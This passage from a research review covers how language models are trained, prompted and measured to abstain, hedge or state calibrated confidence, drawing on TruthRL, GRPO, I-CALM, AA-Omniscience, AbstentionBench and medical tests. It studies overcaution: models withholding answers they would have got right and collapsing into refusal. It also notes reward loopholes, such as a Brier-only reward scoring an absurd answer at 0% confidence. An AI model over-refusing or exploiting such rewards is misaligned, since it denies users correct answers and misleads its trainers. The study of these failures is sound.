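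A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions. The model decided whether to answer by choosing between two fixed first tokens, and Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text. They note that TruthRL, an existing method with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, has reduced hallucination without a runaway increase in refusals. One possible reason is that answering every training question did not lose points overall.

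Some training methods can introduce the opposite error. The common method GRPO samples a group of replies to each question and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If seven replies abstain and one is wrong, the wrong reply's rescaled reward is about −2.65 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this rescaling moves the effective threshold for answering to 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 9, the method would then encourage answers that are 50–90% likely to be right, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

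Even without a collapse, developers have little control over how often a trained model abstains. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with TruthRL, giving abstentions a reward of −0.5, 0 or +0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards.

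Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a looser threshold not used in training. At 75%, it answered about 1% of questions and withheld 94–95% of the correct answers that a separate estimate had rated above the threshold. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered to 93–94%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request for brevity still eliminated most abstentions.

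### Applying the threshold outside the model

A separate program can instead apply the threshold to the model's answers, which ensures that a stricter threshold never increases coverage. Moon tried this on the 12 checkpoints, using P(True) rescaled to match accuracy on questions with known answers. The last column below is an approximation from Moon's averages.

| Threshold | Questions answered, "I abstain" line | Questions answered, external threshold | Right, of answers shown by external threshold | Right answers withheld by external threshold |
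|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% | about 30% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% | about 70% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% | about 90% |

At 50%, the external threshold scored higher than the added line, apparently because the model answered far more questions with it. At 75%, there was no clear difference. The high rates of false abstention at stricter thresholds result partly from the rule itself, but a better confidence signal would reduce them, and a perfect one would eliminate them at any threshold.

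A model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so comparing this approach with trained abstention requires equal coverage. Zhang and colleagues set external thresholds so that the untrained models answered the same share of questions as the versions trained with TruthRL. Of the questions that the trained models declined, the untrained models would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by an external filter based on semantic entropy. Under either method, between 15% and 16% of abstentions were therefore false, meaning that the untrained models would have answered correctly.

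TruthRL still had a lower error rate because it had also made the models better at answering. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and used a probe to withhold low-confidence answers. This gave an average error rate of 26.0%, compared with 27.4% for TruthRL at the same coverage. The gain is small, and TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons, but a developer can change the confidence threshold without retraining the model.

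Terven and colleagues also found external selection more reliable in experiments with Qwen3-14B. They trained a separate selector to judge the model's answers and compared it with a calibrated P(True) filter at thresholds of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Their changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent improvement. One difficulty was that when none of the sampled replies to a question abstains, a stricter threshold lowers all their rewards equally, so training doesn't push the model toward abstaining.

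External thresholds can fail when the questions change. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 85%, fewer than 15% of the answers shown should have been wrong, but 33.8% were. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector's score was negative and worse than the score for always abstaining. The automatic grading marked some correct answers wrong, but correcting a sample of the grades did not make the score positive.

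The direction of the change also affects which errors occur. Moon found that a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA let through too many wrong answers on PopQA's more obscure questions, while one calibrated on PopQA made the model abstain on too many TriviaQA questions that it would have answered correctly.

Conformal methods use calibration questions with known answers to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration questions with the new ones would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails when the calibration questions are about common subjects and the new ones are about obscure subjects.

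The guarantee may also cover less than a user expects. Terven and colleagues point out that conformal abstention limits the chance of showing a wrong answer across all questions, including those the system declines. A limit of 5% allows five wrong answers per 100 questions, so if the system answers only ten of them, half of its answers could be wrong. If the confidence signal is poor, a strict limit also causes many false abstentions.

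### Prompting with incentives

Changing the prompt requires neither training nor access to the model's internals. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for an answer and its confidence, and tells it that the payoffs are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected payoff when *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, so the threshold is 70%. The prompt also lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

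The questions came from PopQA. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, which revealed the right answers it had withheld. They compared I-CALM with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with an external threshold on stated confidence, set to match I-CALM's coverage.

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given | Right answers withheld |
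|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain instruction | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | External threshold | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain instruction | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | External threshold | 71% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain instruction | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
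| Llama 3 8B | External threshold | 45% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

I-CALM caused far fewer false abstentions than the external threshold for Llama and slightly fewer for Gemini. The external threshold did slightly better for GPT-5 mini. Asking for confidence seems to prevent excessive caution, since removing that request cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%. Removing the payoffs raised its coverage to 76% but also increased errors among its answers.

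With I-CALM, all three models were still wrong on more than 30% of the questions they answered, and Llama was wrong on about half. If they had answered only when they had at least a 70% chance of being right, at most 30% of their answers would have been wrong.

The models also responded weakly to the size of the payoffs. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering to 99.4%, but the error rate among answers stayed at about 42%. A reward of 40 for abstaining cut the error rate to 28.5%. Abstaining always scores higher than answering under that reward, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. As in Moon's experiments, the prompt seems to change a model's general willingness to answer more than it sets a precise threshold. The effect also varies by model. The same plain instruction made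 Gemini withhold 16% of its right answers and Llama 99%, so developers need to test a prompt on each model they use it with.

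## How often current models answer wrongly or decline

On difficult factual questions, the most accurate current model gives a wrong answer about one time in eight. This estimate comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its replies were wrong. It declined or gave an incomplete answer in the other 9%.

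Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which for Fable 5.2 works out at about 57%. Both figures describe the same replies.

### What the hallucination rate counts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer, and the model has no search tool. The model is told to give just the answer, but also that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

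With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect replies, and *a* abstentions, the two measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

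The table shows how much this can differ from the share of all replies that are wrong. Most of the figures are calculated from published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores, including the 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
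|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

Rounding matters most for Fable 5.2, whose hallucination rate could be from 51% to 63%. Its row is also not directly comparable with the others because it comes from version 1.1 of the test. For that version, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, then added new ones, leaving 3,000 in total. Most models score lower on the new version, so the changes are unlikely to explain why Fable 5.2 does so much better than the 2025 models.

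Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four 2025 models, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's. More than half of each model's answers were wrong. Haiku made fewer errors because it answered far fewer questions. The last column shows how reliable a model's answers are, while the hallucination rate reflects what the model does when it lacks the answer.

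The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 12 wrong and declines or only partly answers 9, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 it doesn't answer correctly, or 57%. If it learned the answers to 5 of those 9, it would still get 12 wrong, but its rate would rise to 12 out of 16, or 75%.

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its widely quoted Intelligence Index, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. If a model with Fable 5.2's results gave one more right answer instead of abstaining, its index score would fall slightly, because the rise in its hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

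News reports sometimes treat the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Google's model hallucinated "at 4.2% on factual questions". That rate is calculated only from the questions the model didn't get right, so the share of all its replies that were wrong must be smaller.

### Knowledge and willingness to decline

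Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. The most accurate models are not always the most likely to decline when they don't have the right answer. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, but it answers wrongly instead of declining on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

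Voss reports that Carbon's rate was the lowest among models that got at least 45% of questions right. Carbon therefore answered wrongly or declined on at most 55% of questions, and at most 2.3% of its replies were wrong. Which of Carbon and Fable 5.2 is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable 5.2 has the higher net score. With a penalty of 9, the same replies would earn Fable 5.2 about 79 − 108 = −29 points per 100 questions and Carbon at least 24. This comparison might slightly understate Fable 5.2's score, since it might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the higher penalty.

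The small model's low rate is much less impressive. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were generally more accurate, so a model of this size probably gets few questions right. If it got 5% right, a hallucination rate of 8% would mean about 8% wrong answers and 87% abstentions or partial answers. It would then give more wrong answers than right ones, despite having one of the lowest hallucination rates in the ranking.

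Size doesn't reliably lower the hallucination rate either. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) quotes version 1 rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and 28% for GLM-5.2 (753 billion), and argues from this that large models learn to always have an answer. But the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than size, and the post also gives a rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5, which it describes as one of the biggest models in the world. Differences in post-training could explain the pattern just as well.

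Hallucination rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and these differ between models. For Fable 5.2, they are a hard fifth of the test and may include more facts about which the training data is misleading. A model could have a higher rate on such questions even if it were equally willing to decline.

The test counts some hedged guesses as abstentions. In an example from the grading instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, but that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as "not attempted". The same two names without the disclaimer would get a different grade.

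AA-Omniscience does not measure false abstention, so its results don't show how often Carbon declined a question it would have answered correctly. Measuring this would require making the model guess after it declines, as Kalai and colleagues in effect did by telling GPT-5-mini never to abstain on SimpleQA. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. However, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

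The results also depend on the prompt, which allows models to decline but sets no penalty for errors. In Moon's experiments, naming an abstaining reply can change how often models abstain far more than changing the threshold does. Some of the difference between Fable 5.2 and Carbon could therefore come from how each responds to that one instruction, and testing several wordings would show how much.

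### Questions with no right answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so a model that knew enough would never need to decline. *AbstentionBench* instead asks questions that a model should decline however much it knows. Its 20 datasets include questions about unknown future events, questions with false premises and problems that lack necessary context. For example, a model can't know who will win the 2062 World Cup, or calculate a train's speed without being given a distance and a time.

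The researchers tested 20 models and used another model to judge whether each reply abstained, so a model did not have to use a fixed phrase. Larger models were not much better at abstaining, and training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises.

A carefully written system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question, made the models abstain more often. The prompt gave them no new facts about the questions, so at least some of their failures to abstain came from their default behaviour. But the main score is recall, the share of questions a model declines out of those it should decline, so it does not show whether the prompt also made models decline questions they should have answered.

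The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be out of date. As with SelfAware, good results would be weak evidence that a model recognises what it doesn't know.

### Two medical tests

Multiple-choice questions make abstention easy to count because declining is one of the options, but the result depends on what that option says. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so any other choice was wrong.

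| Model | Right, original options | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Mean stated confidence, before and after removal | Wrong with confidence above 80%, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 19% | 81%, 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 38% | 91%, 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 37% | 90%, 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 24% | 99%, 100% | 76% |

Choosing at random would select the abstaining option 25% of the time, so GPT-5 did worse than chance and Mistral did about as well as chance. The study also tested Llama 3 8B, but the results it reports for that model are inconsistent, with 83% of answers wrong with high confidence but only 80% wrong overall.

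GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but its stated confidence fell more than GPT-4o's. About 81% of its answers were wrong, and roughly three quarters of those had a stated confidence of 80% or less. So GPT-5 seems to have detected a problem without basing its choice on it. An external threshold of 80% confidence would have caught most of these errors, but it would probably also have withheld many right answers to the original questions, where GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%.

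The low abstention rates are hard to interpret because the option to abstain was worded "insufficient information." The researchers removed the correct answer but kept all the clinical details, so a model that worked out the right diagnosis would have had enough information and needed an option such as "none of these." Some models may have picked the closest remaining diagnosis for that reason, and a version with both wordings would help to separate this from overconfidence.

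The study did not measure false abstention either. The abstaining option never appeared alongside the right answer, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%.

In another part of the study, the researchers did not alter the options but added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure. But the questions contained the same details as before, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 82–84%, so its steady confidence of about 80% was reasonable. Much lower confidence would have made GPT-5 less well calibrated.

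MedAbstain, a test by Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, avoids some of these problems by changing the information and the options separately. It uses questions from US medical licensing exams and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, in four versions:

1. The original question.
2. The original question with an added option to abstain.
3. The question with key details removed.
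4. The question with key details removed and an added option to abstain.

The second version keeps the correct answer available, so declining to answer can be a mistake. In the fourth version, the model has a real reason to decline. GPT-4.1-mini selected which details to remove.

Machcha and colleagues used a conformal method to measure uncertainty as the number of answer options needed for a 90% chance of including the right one. The more options a model needs, the less confident it is. For most models, adding an option to abstain increased this number much more than removing clinical details did. They conclude that explicit abstention options are central to safe behaviour.

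However, part of this effect may come from adding any extra option. The model can assign probability to the new option, and the option can itself enter the set, so the set can grow even if the model is no less confident in the diagnosis. Adding an irrelevant fifth diagnosis instead of the option to abstain would show how much of the increase comes from abstention itself.

Human annotators reviewed some of the questions with missing details and judged that a model should decline 77.6% of them. By their judgments, 71.4% of the model's abstentions were appropriate (its precision), but it declined only 13.2% of the questions it should have declined (its recall). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should.

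The second conclusion is sound, but the first is doubtful. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions:

| | Model declined | Model answered | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators would decline | 5 | 33 | 13% |
| Annotators would answer | 2 | 9 | 18% |

On these numbers, the model was no more likely to decline a question when it should than when it should not. Declining at random would have given a precision of about 78%, slightly above the 71% observed. Unnecessary abstentions were rare only because the model rarely abstained. The 18% figure is based on two false abstentions, so it is too uncertain to use as an estimate for other questions. It also doesn't measure false abstention in the strict sense, because the annotators judged whether declining was appropriate, not whether the model would have picked the right option.

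In MedAbstain, turning on the "thinking mode" of Qwen models slightly reduced abstention in both sets of questions and slightly improved accuracy. Machcha and colleagues note that this agrees with *AbstentionBench*. Because the comparison switched reasoning on and off in the same models, it doesn't show what reasoning training itself changed. Step-by-step prompts and solved examples made little difference to abstention.

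### Chatbots that change their answers

Benchmarks usually score one answer per question, but a chatbot may give a different answer the next day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. It manually assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID, and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

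Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Full Fact also found other recurring errors. Some models presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some of these errors may be stable, so repeating the questions daily would not reveal them.

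This assessment does not score abstention separately. Its transparency score covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, but does not show how often the chatbot declined a question it could have answered.

In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before publishing its own fact checks, then asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models at first accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok later corrected its answer using the fact check, but the two Gemini models repeated the error. Grok also withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

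The 39 errors do not give an error rate without the total number of answers. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

A changed answer in either project is not necessarily an unstable error. A chatbot with web access may have found better evidence in a new fact check, or the developer may have updated the model between the days tested. Asking the same question many times within an hour, with the same model and the same search results, would show how much of the change comes from the model's own uncertainty.

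## Hedges and stated confidence

A model that is unsure of an answer can hedge, give a probability, answer less specifically or leave out the claims it doubts, instead of stating the answer flatly or declining. Checking only whether the claims are true is a poor test of such replies, because when the date is wrong, "3 July" and "possibly 3 July" count as the same mistake.

| Reply | Example | What counts as an error |
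|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think it was 3 July" | The doubt expressed is stronger or weaker than the model's real uncertainty |
| Stated percentage | "3 July, 30% likely" | Of many answers marked 30%, far more or far fewer than 30% are right |
| Less specific answer | "Sometime in autumn" | The vaguer claim is also false, or the model could have safely said more |
| Omission | A biography with no birth date | A remaining claim is false, or the model left out something it knew |

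A single outcome cannot show that a stated percentage was wrong. If a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the claim turns out to be false, the percentage may still have been accurate, since about seven in ten such claims should be false. But if nearly all the claims the model rates at 30% turn out to be true, that percentage is too low, even though the claims are correct.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

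In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were apparently the first to show that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each example contained GPT-3's own answer, right or wrong, and a target confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. These targets were crude, because an easy question such as 10 × 10 would get a low target if GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication.

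The researchers then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic and measured the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the gap was 0.220. It was 0.341 when using a constant percentage chosen to fit the training questions, and 0.374 when using the probabilities of the answer's tokens. GPT-3 was right far more often on these questions than on the training questions, so it had to raise its confidence to do well. It did, but not by enough.

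On multiplication and division, the trained model scored 0.155, about the same as the constant percentage (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104). Lin and colleagues conclude that the skill carried over to both kinds of question, but only the first result is good evidence for this.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The squared gap in these tests is the Brier score, (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A claim marked 30% likely scores 0.09 if it is false and 0.49 if it is true.

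Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the year of a battle. If it says 30%, its expected score is

$$0.3 \times (0.3-1)^2 + 0.7 \times (0.3-0)^2 = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21$$

If it says 90%, the expected score is 0.57, and if it says 0%, it is 0.30. For a true chance *p* of being right, the expected score is always

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first part does not depend on the model's stated confidence, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore gets the best score when its stated confidence equals its real chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

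Unlike expected calibration error, the Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards a model for assigning higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are right. A model that gives every answer a 30% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another model gives 40 of the answers a 60% chance, and 24 of those are right. It gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of those are right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.15.

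### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a percentage, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at 100% earns −1, and a wrong answer at 0% earns 0. The expected reward is provably highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states it honestly, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

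Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, brings this problem back. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

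Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs of text, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs containing the necessary facts. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty and then gave a percentage. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

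| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for right answers has a calibration error that matches its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, which suggests that it gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer. Adding the Brier score in training corrected most of this overconfidence on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy.

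Much of the improvement came from learning the right average level of confidence. The new model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always gave 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. The new model's percentages also separated right answers from wrong ones, but only moderately well (AUROC 0.69).

The written analysis of uncertainty helped less than the reward did. The new model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. Asking the model trained only for right answers to write an analysis lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

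In a separate experiment on mathematics, the Brier reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed at about 73%. A second model, trained to judge the first one's answers, was equally well calibrated and better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67). Training a model to state its own confidence takes less compute than running two models, but is not always more informative.

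The new model was still overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar weakness in a model trained with a Brier reward on factual questions. The model's calibration error was about 16% on factual questions and 33% on school mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

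### Do hedges match the model's uncertainty?

People usually express doubt in words, and a model that does the same can give correct answers that a more cautious system would withhold. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by abstaining required discarding 52% of its correct answers. They argue that the model should instead hedge its doubtful answers, and that a suitably hedged error is not a hallucination.

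Yona and colleagues judge a hedge by its faithfulness, meaning how well the words match the model's own uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am unsure" that it might well contradict itself. A model can meet this standard without any information about whether its answer is right, so a stable error stated with full confidence counts as faithful. They call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

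*MetaFaith* (2025) gives a formula for faithfulness. For a reply with *N* claims, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\big|$$

where dec is how certain claim $A_n$ sounds, from 0 to 1, and conf is the model's internal confidence in it, which researchers usually estimate from repeated answers. Take the reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the first claim sounds fully certain and no repeated answer contradicts it, so its gap is 0. If "possibly" sounds 50% certain but 90% of repeated answers are consistent with 1961, the gap for the second claim is 0.4. The score is then 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

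This formula depends on how people understand "possibly", but a model might use the word consistently in its own way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in sentences containing it. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

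The prediction was off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on questions of the same kind and 0.12 to 0.29 on different kinds, so the same phrase meant different things in different subjects. Different hedges also had similar average confidence, although confidence in individual sentences ranged from about 0 to 1.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across question sets, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedge at all therefore seems more informative than which hedge they choose. Liu and Cohan prompted the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, so hedges in ordinary conversation may behave differently.

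Fine-tuning could make hedges more consistent. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples a model's answers, adds hedges that match how often the answers agree, and trains the model on the hedged answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites replies after the model produces them, and notes that the rewritten hedges can only be as good as the confidence signal they are based on.

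### Steering the words of doubt

A simple change to a model's activations can also control how much it hedges, at least in small models. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models short factual questions and had another model score how much doubt each answer expressed. At each layer, they averaged the activations for questions that drew doubtful answers and for questions that drew assertive ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to the activations made replies more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The direction from one set of questions also worked on two others.

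A model's expressed doubt did not closely follow the spread of its answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure exaggerates the mismatch because Llama refused about 31% of those questions every time, and identical refusals have a semantic entropy near zero even though they express complete doubt.

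Ji and colleagues used the direction to bring the doubt a model expresses closer to its semantic entropy. When an answer seemed likely to be a hallucination, they steered the activations towards doubt, and steered harder the more semantic entropy exceeded the expressed doubt. In their example, a model that had named Bournemouth as England's 29th largest city answers "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth?" after steering. Across four models, steering cut confident hallucinations by an average of 29.6%.

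None of this reduction came from more correct answers. The paper's figures make it possible to split the change into wrong answers that disappeared, almost always because the model now declined, and wrong answers that remained but now carried a hedge. These are net changes per 100 questions, averaged over the three question sets:

| Model | Fall in confident wrong answers | Wrong answers replaced by refusals | Wrong answers now hedged | Right answers lost |
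|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.8 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

On average, refusals account for about 54% of the fall and hedges for the other 46%. The models lost roughly one right answer for every four wrong answers they stopped giving. This is a reasonable trade for many uses, but more than half of the benefit comes from ordinary abstention.

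The doubt direction also accounts for only part of the drop in confident hallucinations. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations in random directions on the same flagged answers reduced confident hallucinations by about 4 per 100 questions, compared with about 10 for the doubt direction. On TriviaQA, the random push produced three quarters of the doubt direction's effect.

Stronger steering can turn a hedge into a refusal. Without steering, one model correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan. With weak steering, it added that it was uncertain, and with strong steering, it said that it could not verify the name. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently, because it relies on semantic entropy. When asked for a third divided by a half, a model repeatedly treated "a third" as 3 and answered 6, and its semantic entropy was zero.

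### Dropping claims from long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a reader can't tell from a single hedge at the top which ones to doubt. Linguistic calibration addresses this by matching the confidence expressed in each claim to the claim's accuracy. Band and others (2024), cited by Ji and colleagues, trained models to state in words how likely their claims were to be right. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) object in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that people may not know what probability "likely" or "I guess" stands for, and that software using the text may not be able to interpret a hedged claim.

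Another option is to remove the doubtful claims. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) describes a conformal method by Mohri and Hashimoto, which uses replies whose errors are already known to decide which claims to drop. With a target of 90%, all the remaining claims should be correct in at least 90% of replies. A reply counts as an error if it still contains even one false claim.

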